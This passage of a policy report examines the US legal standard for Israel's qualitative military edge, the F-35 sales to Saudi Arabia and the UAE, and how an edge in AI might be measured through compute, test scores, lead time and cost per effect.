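# Can a qualitative military edge be defined and maintained for AI capabilities?

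## What a qualitative military edge is

A qualitative military edge (QME) is the advantage a country has over more numerous opponents because its military equipment is better. The term is used mainly in American policy on arms sales to the Middle East. The *Naval Vessel Transfer Act of 2008* made it a legal standard. When the executive branch certifies to Congress a proposed arms sale to any Middle Eastern country other than Israel, it must include a finding that the sale will not adversely affect Israel's edge over the threats it faces. In such a sale, the United States is the supplier, Israel is the edge holder, and the buyer is the recipient.

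In September 2026 the State Department approved the possible sale of 48 F-35 stealth fighters to Saudi Arabia. Morganbesser (2026) wrote in *Saudi Arabia notches win with F-35 sale* that Congress still had to review the sale and that opposition there was likely. Israel is the only country in the region that flies the F-35, and the department stated in its notice that the sale "will not alter the military balance in the region", according to Ynetnews' *US approves potential $24.3 billion sale of 48 F-35s to Saudi Arabia* (2026). That finding is open to doubt, but officials could count and compare aircraft when they made it.

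Ten months earlier, the US had approved chip sales to the same region. In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, the Commerce Department authorized G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and Humain, a Saudi company, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, which are used to build and run AI systems. The approval depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", as quoted in Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). The QME law did not require a finding about Israel for these sales because it covers only defense articles and defense services, meaning weapons, military equipment and related help.

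So a government can judge, rightly or wrongly, whether 48 fighters would narrow an ally's advantage. Could it make the same judgment about 35,000 chips, or about access to an AI model over the internet? The answer matters to Israel's commanders. On 2 December 2026 Lieutenant General Eyal Zamir, the chief of staff of the Israel Defense Forces, told a conference in Tel Aviv that AI was letting Israel's enemies narrow technology gaps that had taken decades to establish, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Eyal Zamir warns how AI 'allows enemies to narrow tech gaps'*.

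### From NATO to Israel

*Israel's Qualitative Military Edge and Possible U.S. Arms Sales* (Sharp, Zanotti and colleagues, 2020), a study for the research service of the US Congress, traces the idea to the defense of Western Europe during the Cold War. The Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, outnumbered American and allied forces in Europe, so US planners often told lawmakers that the country had to keep a "qualitative edge" in defense systems. The study cites as an example an army general's 1972 testimony at hearings on the military research budget. At that time, the edge was a reason to spend money on one's own weapons. When the idea was applied to Israel, it also became a reason to refuse or alter weapons sales to others.

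Israel had by then reached the same idea without American help. Wunderle and Briere (2008), two serving American officers who had worked on Middle East planning for the Joint Staff, recount this history in *U.S. Foreign Policy and Israel's Qualitative Military Edge*. In 1953 David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, set out the principle that Israel would always have fewer soldiers and weapons than the Arab world and must make up for it in quality. France supplied much of Israel's high-quality weaponry until it embargoed arms to Israel after the 1967 war. In 1968 President Lyndon Johnson approved the sale of F-4 Phantom fighters, which Wunderle and Briere treat as the first American precedent. After the October 1973 war the US quadrupled its aid and, in their words, "tacitly adopted" the doctrine.

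In a written answer to a House subcommittee in 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig said that a central aim of US policy since the 1973 war had been "to ensure that Israel maintains a qualitative military edge". Presidents and secretaries of state repeated the promise for the next quarter of a century, but none of them defined the term. Wunderle and Briere wrote in January 2008 that there was still no official American definition, and their interviews suggested that several administrations had preferred not to have one.

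In 2006, Israel's government presented American defense officials with its definition of a qualitative military edge, which was a military advantage sufficient to deter any "foreseeable" combination of forces and, if deterrence failed, to defeat it quickly. American officials tended to speak of any "likely" combination. This difference matters because nearly every Arab state is a foreseeable enemy of Israel if one looks far enough ahead, and on that reading the US could hardly arm the Gulf states that it wanted as partners against Iran. Wunderle and Briere thought neither government had settled which adversaries the edge should be measured against.

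Congress gave a partial answer that October. As chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Representative Howard Berman got the language of a bill he had sponsored into an act that otherwise dealt largely with transferring old warships. A Senate staff member later told Sharp and colleagues that earlier reviews had been ad hoc and that some congressional staff had found them too subjective. The law was meant to make the process more regular and objective, so it defined the term and required an ongoing assessment of Israel's edge as well as a finding on each sale.

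### What the definition contains

Under the first part of the definition, Israel must have "the ability to counter and defeat any credible conventional military threat" while suffering only "minimal damages and casualties". A state that could beat its neighbors only in a long and bloody war would have no edge by this definition, however good its equipment. The U.S. Congress did not put a figure on "minimal", so an assessor has to decide how many losses are too many.

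Under the statute, Israel is to achieve this outcome by "superior military means", which must be superior in their "technical characteristics". This is narrower than the traditional American view of an edge and closer to the Israeli one. According to Wunderle and Briere, American strategists counted leadership, training, logistics, morale and even the reliability of alliances, whereas Israel talked about particular weapons when it argued with Washington about arms sales. But Wunderle and Briere also cite Kenneth Pollack, a historian of Arab armies, who concluded that the effectiveness of the opposing forces decided the Arab-Israeli wars more than numbers or equipment did. If Pollack is right, the law requires an outcome but relies on one of its lesser causes to produce it. The law can be defended on practical grounds, because a supplier controls what it sells but has much less influence over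 how well anyone's officers lead.

The definition covers more than weapons. It expressly includes "command, control, communication, intelligence, surveillance, and reconnaissance capabilities", and much of the military work one would give to an AI system is of this kind, such as finding vehicles in satellite pictures or sorting intercepted messages. Nothing in the wording prevents such a system from counting as part of Israel's edge. But the duty to make a QME determination arises only when someone proposes to sell a defense article or defense service. A similar AI system that is neither could therefore be sold to a neighbor without a determination.

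The law also requires Israel to possess its superior means "in sufficient quantity". Israel must have enough for the task, but it need not have more than its opponents. In practice, officials consider quality and quantity together. When the Saudi F-35 sale was first under discussion, Al-Monitor (2025) reported that the US could keep the Saudi jets inferior through the software it allowed on them. It also reported that Saudi Arabia would get no more than two squadrons, while Israel had two in service and a third on order.

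The act's definition covers threats from any individual state, any "possible coalition of states", and non-state actors, which include armed groups such as Hezbollah. "Possible" is broad, closer to Israel's "foreseeable" than to the American "likely", though the requirement that a threat be "credible" narrows the definition. A buyer that is friendly now can later become an opponent. Sharp and colleagues recall that the Shah of Iran, an American ally, ordered 160 F-16 fighters three years before the revolution of 1979 overthrew the monarchy. No aircraft had yet arrived, and Israel eventually took 55 of them. The threat must also be "conventional", which excludes nuclear weapons. The act does not define "conventional" further, so it gives no direct guidance on whether a cyberattack would qualify.

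Later amendments expanded what the government must explain to Congress about a sale, but the current text in the U.S. Code's *Reports and certifications to Congress on military exports* keeps this definition. The definition is still comparative, so Israel can lose part of its edge without losing any aircraft if someone else acquires better ones.

### Three relations that share one word

People use "edge" for at least three different relations between states, and arguments about AI often slide from one to another.

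The QME law concerns an ally's edge over its neighbors. The US supplies both sides, or could, and commits to keeping one of them ahead. The law does not require American superiority. It would be satisfied if Israel's equipment were better than its neighbors', even if a third country's were better than everyone else's.

Most American policy on AI deals with the supplier's edge over a rival, in practice the US edge over China. The American Bazaar reported that Washington had at first opposed direct chip exports to state-backed AI companies in the Gulf, and had set up export controls to stop American technology from reaching China through Gulf countries. When the Commerce Department later approved the sales to G42 and Humain, it said the aim was to "promote continued American AI dominance". Both policies were meant to keep the US ahead of China, the first by keeping chips out of the Gulf and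 the second by having the Gulf build on American ones.

A supplier may also keep an edge over its own allies, even the most favored, as the US does over Israel with the F-35. Sharp and colleagues note that the US government and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, keep exclusive access to the aircraft's software code, which Israel cannot alter. Israel won the right to add its own electronics, on condition that Americans did the coding. A similar concern now arises with AI. In *Israel built the Iron Dome*, a November 2026 opinion piece in The Jerusalem Post, the writer urges the government to pay for a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models available. Without one, the writer argues, Israel will have to ask permission to defend itself against the next cyberattack. This assumes that a foreign supplier would hesitate at the critical moment, but relying on a foreign model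 would be the same kind of dependence as relying on F-35 code.

A single arms deal can raise all of these issues, as the Saudi F-35s show. The State Department's notice on the deal addressed the regional balance. A Defense Intelligence Agency report, described by Ynetnews, covered the risk that China might gain access to the aircraft's radar and surveillance technology through Saudi bases or Chinese telecommunications equipment. Any buyer of the jets will also depend on the US for software and spare parts. An official could be satisfied on one of these points and still be alarmed about another.

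The relations can also conflict, since Israel and the Gulf states are on opposite sides in the first but on the same side in the second. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) describes Israel, the UAE and Qatar as deepening their cooperation with Washington while the Trump administration tries to reduce China's edge in technology. A policymaker concerned mainly with China has reason to equip all three, but one concerned with Israel's edge has to ask what the UAE and Qatar will be able to do with what they get. Wunderle and Briere had already described a similar conflict, in which arming a Gulf state may weaken Israel's edge over that state but strengthen the common front against Iran.

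### The AI terms

An AI model is a computer program whose behavior comes from a very large collection of numbers, called weights, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Developers produce the weights by training. They give the model examples or tasks, measure how far its output is from what they wanted, adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this an enormous number of times. The largest models have a trillion or more weights, but a person can still copy them as a file onto a few ordinary disk drives. Anyone with that file and the machines to run it can use the model.

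Those machines depend on AI chips, processors that carry out very many simple calculations at the same time. The GB300 is one. Compute is the computing power that such chips provide, and for a training run one can express it as a total number of arithmetic operations:

total operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × seconds of running × share of capacity in use

For example, a thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second deliver about 3.5 × 10^24 operations if they run for 100 days at 40% of capacity. The same chips can run a model after training it, and the amount of compute then limits how many copies can work at once and how long each can spend on a problem. A buyer of chips therefore gets the means to train its own models, or to run someone else's on a larger scale, rather than any particular ability.

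Developers release models in two main ways. Many keep the weights on their own computers and sell access over the internet, which lets them monitor use, refuse some requests and cut customers off. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and cannot monitor or restrict the copies that others run. AI can cross a border as chips, as a file of weights or as paid online access, and the supplier's control afterwards differs greatly among the three.

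Developers and outside testers run capability evaluations to learn what a model can do. They give the model tasks, such as finding security flaws in software or answering expert questions in biology, and score the results. Aircraft designers decide range and payload in advance, whereas AI developers choose how to train a model but discover many of its abilities only by testing it. The scores depend partly on the instructions, tools and computing time that the testers allow, so two competent teams can test the same model and reach different conclusions about its abilities.

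## How the United States assesses Israel's edge before an arms sale

American officials work largely in secret, both on the ongoing assessment of Israel's edge and on the findings about individual sales. But the statute, the Pentagon's published notices and accounts by people close to the process give a fair picture of how it works.

### The running assessment

Under a note in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the President must carry out an "empirical and qualitative assessment" of how far Israel has an edge over the military threats to it. The assessment must be continuous and robust enough to "facilitate comparability of data over concurrent years" (presumably meaning successive years). Officials must use the results when they review requests for American weapons from countries in the Middle East. Comparability matters because ten sales over ten years could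 do Israel's edge a great deal of harm even if each sale does little, and officials could detect the gradual change only by comparing similar measurements over time.

In June 2009 President Obama assigned these duties to the Secretary of State, to be carried out in coordination with the Secretary of Defense. The first report to Congress was due at the end of that month, and a new one is due every four years. Two years after each report, officials must reevaluate the assessment and consult the foreign affairs committees of both chambers. In July 2012, as governments were falling across the Arab world, Congress used another part of Title 22 of the U.S. Code to request an extra report within 180 days on Israel's edge "in light of current trends and instability in the region". That report could replace the next four-yearly one if their due dates were close, so the request may only have brought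 one report forward.

The statute prescribes no way of measuring the edge. Military analysts do have published methods for scoring the quality of forces. WEI/WUV, which the US Army developed in the 1970s for ground forces, compares each weapon with a reference weapon of the same kind. TASCFORM, which a contractor developed for the Pentagon, scores aircraft and other arms on features such as range, payload and maneuverability. Methods of this kind come down to a weighted sum:

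force score = sum, over all weapon types, of (number held × quality score × weight for that category)

Suppose one country has 50 fighters and its neighbor has 48 of the same basic type. If an analyst gives every jet a quality score of 1, the totals are 50 and 48, which is close to parity. If the analyst instead gives the first country's jets a score of 1.3 for their modifications, its total rises to 65. Nearly all of its edge then comes from a score that the analyst had to choose.

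Adding up the value of individual weapons also misses how they make each other more effective. Sharp and colleagues note that the F-35's sensors and data links give Israel's older fighters a picture of the battlefield that no neighboring air force has, so each F-35 makes the rest of the fleet more valuable. According to Wunderle and Briere, Israel considers such synergy when it judges a threat, along with how near the weapon would be to Israel, whether the buyer could pass it on and what precedent the sale would set. It is not publicly known whether American officials use a scoring formula for the QME assessment.

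### From a buyer's request to a notice in Congress

A government-to-government sale begins when the buyer sends a letter of request. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency, the part of the Pentagon that runs such sales, then manages the case. Defense officials evaluate the request, review whether the buyer can be trusted with the technology, and draft an offer. If the sale exceeds a value set by law, the administration must notify Congress by sending a certification before it makes the offer. Below that value, it sends no certification, so it does not have to make a QME determination.

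The congressional committees responsible for arms sales learn of a proposed sale confidentially 20 to 40 days before the formal notice, a practice that dates to a 1976 Defense Department letter. Sharp and colleagues describe this as the stage when lawmakers can get the terms changed without embarrassing the buyer. The formal notice then starts a review period, which lasts 30 days for a country such as Saudi Arabia.

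The QME determination is part of the formal certification. In 2014 Congress added requirements for major defense equipment, which broadly means weapons that cost a great deal to develop or produce. For these, the U.S. Code requires officials to cover four matters:

- Israel's capacity to deal with the improved capabilities that the buyer would gain
- how the sale alters the strategic and tactical balance in the region, and how well Israel could respond
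- any new capacity, capabilities or training that Israel may need as a result
- any further American security assurances that the US has given Israel, or that someone has requested, because of the sale

Congress asked about new capabilities and assurances, and so in effect accepted that a sale that might by itself hurt Israel could still pass once the US had given Israel something in return.

Wunderle and Briere, writing some months before the law passed, reported that the State Department's Bureau of Political-Military Affairs led the assessment. The bureau drew on the Defense Security Cooperation Agency, the Joint Staff, military intelligence, the regional commands and the armed services. At an annual meeting of American and Israeli defense officials, Israel typically presented a list of the systems it considered threatening. For the most sensitive weapons, a separate committee on disclosure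 policy had to agree by consensus before the US could release them. Wunderle and Briere called the result "a subjective calculation" and found no American analytical framework behind it.

The officials involved in the assessment seem to have changed little after 2008. When a senator asked in September 2020 how the State Department would apply the law to an F-35 sale, Under Secretary David Hale replied that a large group at the Pentagon and the State Department would "evaluate based on technical criteria and assessments of security". He did not describe the criteria, but said the group would then make recommendations to the Secretary of State and the US would consult Israel, as it did every year in closed session.

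The public can read only a short file on a proposed sale. The Federal Register's *Arms Sales Notification* (2025) reproduces the one for the sale of 220 Sidewinder air-to-air missiles to Saudi Arabia for $251.8 million. The file describes the missile as a substantial improvement on an older model, lists some of its features, and states that Saudi Arabia can protect the technology about as well as the US can. Its only statement about Israel's edge is that the sale "will not alter the basic military balance in the region". The covering letter also lists an enclosure called "Regional Balance", which went to Congress separately because it is classified, so people outside the government cannot check the reasoning behind that conclusion.

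Congress can try to block a sale through a joint resolution of disapproval, which needs a majority in both chambers and then, if the President vetoes it, two-thirds of each. Members had filed 127 such resolutions since 1974 and one had become law, according to Roll Call's *Sanders effort to block arms sales to Israel falls short in Senate* (2026). That one led President Reagan to postpone a large sale to Jordan in 1985. The administration can also skip the review period by declaring an emergency, as it did in 2019 for 22 sales, worth about $8 billion, to Saudi Arabia, the UAE and others. Both chambers voted to disapprove some of them, and President Trump vetoed the resolutions. Congress has had more success by threatening a resolution, which has at times won limits on the number of weapons, their use or their technology.

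### How Washington protects the edge

American officials have several ways of making a sale compatible with Israel's edge, and most of them are older than the law.

The simplest way to preserve Israel's edge is to let it buy first. Israel received the F-15 in 1976, six years before Saudi Arabia, and the F-16 in 1980, three years before Egypt. Its first F-35s arrived in 2016. A head start gives pilots time to learn what an aircraft can and cannot do, which Sharp and colleagues consider especially valuable with stealth aircraft. The advantage fades as the later buyer's pilots learn too.

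The United States can also preserve Israel's edge by selling it a better version of a weapon or letting it customize the standard one. It has usually done this when Israel and an Arab state fly the same aircraft, but not always. Yuval Steinitz, an Israeli minister, acknowledged in 2020 that the UAE had bought F-16s more advanced than Israel's own. If Israel kept its edge after that sale, it was because of its other advantages, and comparing only the F-16s would have wrongly suggested that the edge was gone.

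The US also withholds accessories and sets conditions. When it first sold F-15s to Saudi Arabia, it held back or delayed fuel tanks and bomb racks that would have made them more useful against Israel. After the 1981 sale of AWACS radar aircraft to Saudi Arabia, Congress legislated conditions on their use and transfer. Withholding fuel tanks can limit which targets an aircraft can reach. Sharp and colleagues give an estimate of roughly 590 nautical miles for how far an F-35 can fly and still return without refueling. The UAE is about 1,150 nautical miles from Israel, so an Emirati F-35 would need a tanker aircraft or extra tanks to reach Israel and return, and the US could refuse to sell them. Conditions can also include inspection. Pakistan had to accept an American team that monitored its F-16s to prevent modification or disclosure to others.

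Finally, the US compensates Israel. Sharp and colleagues list four compensating packages:

| Year | Sale | What the US gave or offered Israel |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | F-15 fighters to Saudi Arabia | Apache and Black Hawk helicopters, and American equipment stored in Israel for Israeli use with US approval |
| 2007 | JDAMs, kits that turn unguided bombs into guided ones, to Saudi Arabia | More advanced JDAMs |
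| 2010 | An arms package including F-15s to Saudi Arabia | 20 additional F-35s |
| 2013 | Advanced F-16s to the UAE | Refueling aircraft, missiles that home in on radars, advanced radar and six V-22 Ospreys |

The timing of the 2010 package shows how closely officials link arms sales to Israel with sales to its neighbors. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported at the time that the Pentagon notified Congress of 84 new F-15s for Saudi Arabia, and upgrades to 70 old ones, less than two weeks after Israel had signed for its first 20 F-35s, which are a generation newer than the F-15.

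The 2013 package was less successful because Israel later canceled its purchase of the Osprey, which it could not afford. The Osprey takes off like a helicopter and flies like an airplane, and the US had never before offered it to another country. A package can therefore add less to Israel's forces than the US announced, and an official who counted the Ospreys when making the determination would have overestimated Israel's edge.

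### The F-35 sale to Saudi Arabia

President Trump announced in November 2025 that the US would sell F-35s to Saudi Arabia. The State Department formally notified Congress on 17 September 2026, estimating that the 48 jets, along with 49 engines, communications equipment, spare parts and support, would cost $24.3 billion. Reuters' *US clears way for $24.3 billion fighter jet sale to Saudi Arabia* (2026) called the sale a significant shift in policy. The Biden administration had considered such a sale only as part of a deal in which Saudi Arabia would normalize relations with Israel.

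In the week of the announcement, officials first explained how Israel would stay ahead. They told reporters that the Saudi jets would lack the advanced weapons and electronic warfare equipment of Israel's, according to Ynet's *US F-35s for Saudi Arabia to omit Israel’s advanced capabilities*. One outside expert also expected the US to withhold the AIM-260, a new air-to-air missile with a range of more than 120 miles, from Saudi Arabia and offer it to Israel.

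The War Zone's *Impact Of Selling F-35s To Saudi Arabia On The Region* (2025) disputes much of this. Only Israel has its own variant of the F-35, and producing a second variant for one modest order would be slow and expensive. So Saudi Arabia would probably get the same standard F-35A as other foreign customers. The US might delay later upgrades or use software to lock some radar and electronic warfare functions, but it would not build a much weaker airplane. According to the article, Israel is also highly unlikely to get the AIM-260 soon.

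On this account, Israel's F-35s would differ from Saudi Arabia's in what Israel has added to them and in who can keep them flying. Israel can operate its jets for an extended period without the manufacturer's support or the online system that manages maintenance and parts. Saudi Arabia could not, so its jets would soon stop flying if the US cut off help. That dependence is a strong safeguard against a war the US opposes, but a weaker one against a surprise attack that lasts a few days, or if Washington hesitates to cut off help.

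The President seemed less committed to the distinction than his officials were. Sitting beside Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, he said that Israel would like the Saudis to get "planes of reduced caliber", but that he thought both countries should get "top of the line".

The War Zone took the two-squadron limit reported in 2025 to mean roughly 24 jets, but Reuters also described the 48 jets in the 2026 notice as two squadrons. Either The War Zone's estimate was too low or the limit was looser than it sounded. Israel has about 50 of the jets and plans to have 75 in total.

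In November 2025, Israel's air force argued in a paper for political leaders that F-35s elsewhere in the region could erode its air superiority. The Israeli government reportedly did not oppose the sale in principle and hoped that Washington would make normal relations with Israel a condition. After the formal notice, Israel National News' *Israel concerned Saudi F-35 sale could undermine IDF’s military edge* (2026) again reported opposition from the defense establishment.

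By then Israeli officials were already planning to ask, as compensation, for weapons that the US had so far refused them, including bombs for deeply buried targets, autonomous strike systems and drone swarms, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel seeks 'compensation' from US for Saudi F-35 deal*. They also wanted a part in developing and producing classified American weapons. Yet the same article describes Israel as struggling to pay for the additional F-15 and F-35 squadrons it already wants, which recalls the canceled Ospreys. One source put the first Saudi delivery five years away. Another official played down the matter, saying Israel's advantage in the air was "mainly in the people".

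In its report on the risk from China, the Defense Intelligence Agency questioned whether American and Saudi forces could secure the sites where the jets would be kept, according to i24NEWS' *US moves ahead with $24.3 billion F-35 sale to Saudi Arabia* (2026). It also noted that China had sold the kingdom ballistic missiles. The risk extends to Israel, because a country that learned to detect the Saudi jets would also know a good deal about detecting Israel's.

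Congress had 30 days to act on the F-35 sale but was away for most of them. The House was in recess until November. The Senate held one of its last votes before November on 24 September, a week into the review period, and that vote was about the war with Iran (Grisales 2026, *In one of their last votes before November, Senate GOP blocks effort*). No vote to block the sale appears to have followed in either chamber. Once the review period ends, the administration may make Saudi Arabia a formal offer. *Would the F-35 Address Saudi Arabia's Air Defense Gaps?*, an October 2026 analysis from the Arab Gulf States Institute, points out that lawmakers can still restrict or modify the sale through ordinary legislation at any time up to delivery. Delivery is years away, so they have plenty of time, but they would also need enough votes to override a veto.

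### What happened to the UAE's F-35s

An earlier sale, of F-35s to the UAE, got past the same point and then failed. In August 2020 the UAE agreed to normalize relations with Israel, and it soon formally requested the jets, which it had wanted for years. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's office said he opposed selling F-35s to any Arab country, even those at peace with Israel. His defense minister, Benny Gantz, went to Washington in September to discuss how to maintain Israel's edge. Israel's requests reportedly included 25 more F-35s, early delivery of refueling aircraft, faster payment of military aid and, once again, Ospreys.

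In late October, after the US Secretary of Defense had promised to preserve the edge, Netanyahu and Gantz announced that Israel would not oppose the sale. Their stated reason was that the US was upgrading Israel's forces. On 9 November, less than three months after the peace agreement, the administration sent Congress a formal notice for up to 50 F-35As, printed in the Congressional Record's *Volume 166, Number 192* (2020). The Algemeiner's *White House Moves Forward With Sale of 50 F-35 Jets to UAE* had put the price at about $10 billion.

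The UAE never received the F-35s. The Biden administration told Congress in 2021 that it would go ahead with the sale, but talks stalled over the UAE's military and technological ties with China and the safeguards Washington wanted for the aircraft, and the UAE suspended them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Trump Says US Will Sell F-35s to Saudi Arabia* also attributes the failure to China. Israel's edge had been the most prominent issue in 2020, and a compensating package settled it. The UAE's ties with China were harder to resolve because the US could not address them by giving Israel more weapons.

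### Is it a real test?

Amir Eshel, who commanded Israel's air force from 2012 to 2017 and was later director general of its defense ministry, criticized the process in The Jerusalem Post in May 2026. "Whereas tanks and planes can be counted, a qualitative edge is difficult to assess", he wrote. He said the Pentagon's method was "open to broad interpretation" and classified, so even Israel could not see the detailed criteria. This suggests that the annual consultations tell Israel more about what Washington has concluded than about how it reached those conclusions.

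Eshel would assess the sale by a harsher standard than Washington appears to use. He advises planners to ignore how friendly a government is today and look only at what its weapons could do. In his scenario, dozens of Saudi F-35s open the way for 200 to 300 other Saudi fighters approaching Israel from several directions. A coalition would raise the number of attackers to between 400 and 600. He concludes that selling about 50 F-35s without strong compensation would severely undermine the edge. The statute covers any "possible coalition", even if this one seems remote. The determination would depend on whether the coalition is also a "credible" threat, and the public notice does not indicate how officials judged that.

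The wording of the notices supports his charge that the standard is elastic. The administration used almost the same sentence about the regional balance for 220 missiles as it did for 48 stealth fighters, the first in any Arab air force. The standard may be sound if the classified analysis differs in each case, but outsiders cannot distinguish it from a formality. The public record also does not show how often the test has stopped a sale. Since the certification must include a finding of no adverse effect, a sale that failed the test would never reach the stage of a formal notice.

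The 2008 law could not prevent a president from deciding on a sale before the QME review. Trump promised the jets in public ten months before the notice to Congress, while officials were still telling reporters that a formal review had to take place. After that, a negative finding would have required them to tell the President to break his promise to the crown prince. In 2020 several former Obama administration officials also complained about the timing of the UAE sale. Two of them wrote that military consultations with Israel on a weapon had typically taken several years and had ended before the notice went to Congress.

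Defenders of the certification requirement can reply that it has its effect earlier, during negotiations. American officials know they will have to certify something about Israel's edge, so they talk to Israel and look for ways to make the certification true. The four packages before 2014 and the Israeli statement of October 2020 fit this description well. On this view, the determination formalizes the outcome of a negotiation, and people should judge it by whether Israel came out safer.

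The reply is reasonable, but it depends on practices that the law does not guarantee. A bill introduced in 2020 would have required the President to consult Israeli officials before making a determination, and a similar earlier bill died without reaching the floor. Compensation also has a drawback for the region, since each round leaves both sides better armed. And Israel's consent does not necessarily mean that it has kept its edge. Its government may accept a package because it wants the peace agreement that comes with the sale, or because it sees that it cannot stop the sale. Gantz acknowledged in September 2020 that the United States decides who receives the F-35.

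### What the assessment relies on

Despite its faults, the process gives officials something definite to assess and several ways to act on the result. It can do so because conventional weapons and the trade in them meet five conditions. The list below is this report's own analysis; neither the statute nor any official sets out these conditions.

1. The item is recognizably military. Nobody needs to debate whether a Sidewinder missile or an F-35 is a defense article. There are disputes at the margin of the law, but they tend to be about geography. Eshel, for example, wants F-35s for Turkey included in QME evaluations although Turkey is not formally a Middle Eastern country.

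2. Officials know how the item performs, and its performance changes slowly. The US has tested and flown the weapons that it sells, and it can describe their range, sensors and munitions before the buyer gets them. A report every four years is tolerable only because a fighter remains much the same aircraft for years at a time. Israel has flown the F-35 for a decade, and it is still widely considered the most advanced fighter in the world.

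3. Better equipment yields better results in war. The legal definition depends on this link, and the evidence for it is mixed. Eshel credits Israel's F-35s with slipping through dense air defenses and striking almost anywhere in Iran in 2025 and 2026. The historian and the Israeli official who put people ahead of machines would say that the same jets might achieve much less with other pilots. The link need only be strong enough that a worse aircraft is a real handicap.

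4. The supplier controls supply. The US decides who gets the F-35, when, with what software and with how many spare parts. Its control over the region's arms as a whole is weaker. Egypt flies French Rafales and Saudi Arabia flies European Typhoons, and Sharp and colleagues ask how well QME policy can work when Russia and China are also selling. If a buyer can get an equivalent elsewhere, an American refusal costs the US a customer without preserving anyone's edge.

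5. The supplier can consult and compensate the edge holder. Israel is a single government with a defense ministry that can state what worries it, and the US has had other weapons to offer that offset the loss. This requires that an offset exist, that the edge holder can afford and use it, and that the recipient does not soon obtain it as well.

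## What an edge in AI would consist of

Nobody has settled what to compare when judging a lead in AI, whereas an official who reviews a fighter sale knows roughly to compare the aircraft, their equipment and the number on each side. A "lead in AI" can mean having more compute, having a model that scores higher on tests, having reached some ability earlier, or getting better results from AI in military work. A country may be ahead in one and behind in another. The QME law offers a way to choose among them, because it protects "superior military means" that Israel holds "in sufficient quantity" and that let it defeat a threat with few losses.

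### More compute

Compute is the easiest of these to count. Scharre (2026), a defense analyst, writes in the *Foreign Affairs* article "Losing the War of the Future" that a country's total compute will determine its AI power, much as manufacturing capacity once determined its economic and military strength. This is partly because compute limits how many AI agents a country can run. An agent is a running copy of a model that uses software tools to work through a long task by itself.

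number of AI agents = compute available ÷ compute per agent, or N = C ÷ k

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one country has 1,000 units of compute and a model that needs 2 units per agent, so it can run 500 agents. A second country has only 600 units, but its model needs 1 unit per agent, so it can run 600. The first country has more compute but fewer agents. It may still be ahead if its agents are much more capable, which a count of agents does not measure. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect national power to depend on both the capability of a country's AI systems and the number of chips available to run them.

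Armed forces can already run short of compute. During the American air campaign against Iran in early 2026, the Pentagon's users went through about 20 billion tokens (the words or parts of words that a model reads or writes) in one day, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026). A heavy individual user, such as a programmer with an expensive account, may use a quarter of a million tokens a day, so the Pentagon's peak matched the usage of about 80,000 such people. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that keeping up with demand was a bigger fear than the adversary.

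Under the statute, compute measures quantity, as the number of squadrons does in a fighter sale. Neither shows whether the means are superior.

### Higher scores and earlier arrival

Test scores come closer to the "technical characteristics" that the statute requires to be superior. If S is a model's score on some test, the score gap at date t is:

G(t) = S_leader(t) − S_follower(t)

This number is easy to calculate but also easy to misread, because most tests have a maximum score. As models approach it, the leader has less room to pull ahead. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, the follower is always one year behind.

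| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's score (out of 100) | 50 | 80 | 95 | 99 |
| Follower's score (out of 100) | 20 | 50 | 80 | 95 |
| Score gap | 30 | 30 | 15 | 4 |

In Year 4 the follower still reaches every score a year after the leader, but an official who watched only the gap in scores would report that the edge had almost disappeared. The gap has narrowed because the test has no questions left that the leader cannot answer, and a harder test might show a gap as wide as before. The gap would also mislead the official if progress slowed to two points a year, because a gap of only four points would then represent two years' work.

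Lead time avoids this problem by comparing dates. If t(c) is the date on which a side reaches capability level c, then:

L(c) = t_follower(c) − t_leader(c)

In the table, the leader reaches 80 in Year 2 and the follower in Year 3, so L(80) is one year, as are L(50) and L(95). A supplier can protect a lead time by selling to the follower later, as the United States did when it let Israel buy the F-15 six years before Saudi Arabia.

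Nobody can measure a lead time until it is over. If the leader reached some level seven months ago and the follower has not reached it yet, the lead is at least seven months, and any larger figure is a forecast. A QME determination would need two forecasts, one with the sale and one without. Suppose officials expect the recipient to reach a certain level 18 months after Israel if the US refuses to sell, and 6 months after if it agrees. The sale would then shorten Israel's lead by 12 months. That estimate depends on the 18-month figure, which is a guess about what the recipient could build, copy or buy elsewhere.

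The value of a lead also depends on the task. A year's lead in finding flaws in an opponent's air-defense software could matter much more than a year's lead in translating documents. Lead time doesn't measure quantity either. A country might reach a capability level first but have only enough compute to run a handful of agents at that level.

### Better results in military tasks

The statute is about an outcome, so an assessor might skip compute and scores and measure what AI does for forces in the field. For example, *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026) cites a March 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which found that AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones reaching their target in Ukraine from about 10–20% to 70–80%. A unit that needed five to ten drones for each arrival now needs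 fewer than two. One Ukrainian company sells guidance modules for $300 per drone. But a drone that reaches its target may not destroy it, and the precision of these strikes remained low.

Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, proposes that the Pentagon buy weapons by a measure of this sort, the cost per effect. American procurement, on this account, rewards accuracy and reliability and neglects what a result costs and how quickly engineers can adapt a weapon. For a weapon that is used up in the attack, the basic sum is:

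cost per hit = cost per weapon ÷ share of weapons that hit

Ruzic's main case is the Lancet, a Russian drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. A Lancet costs $30,000 to $35,000. At the 77.7% hit rate Russia claimed, each hit costs roughly $39,000 to $45,000, while the targets often cost several million. Russia makes the weapon and claimed this rate during wartime, so the true cost per hit could be well above that.

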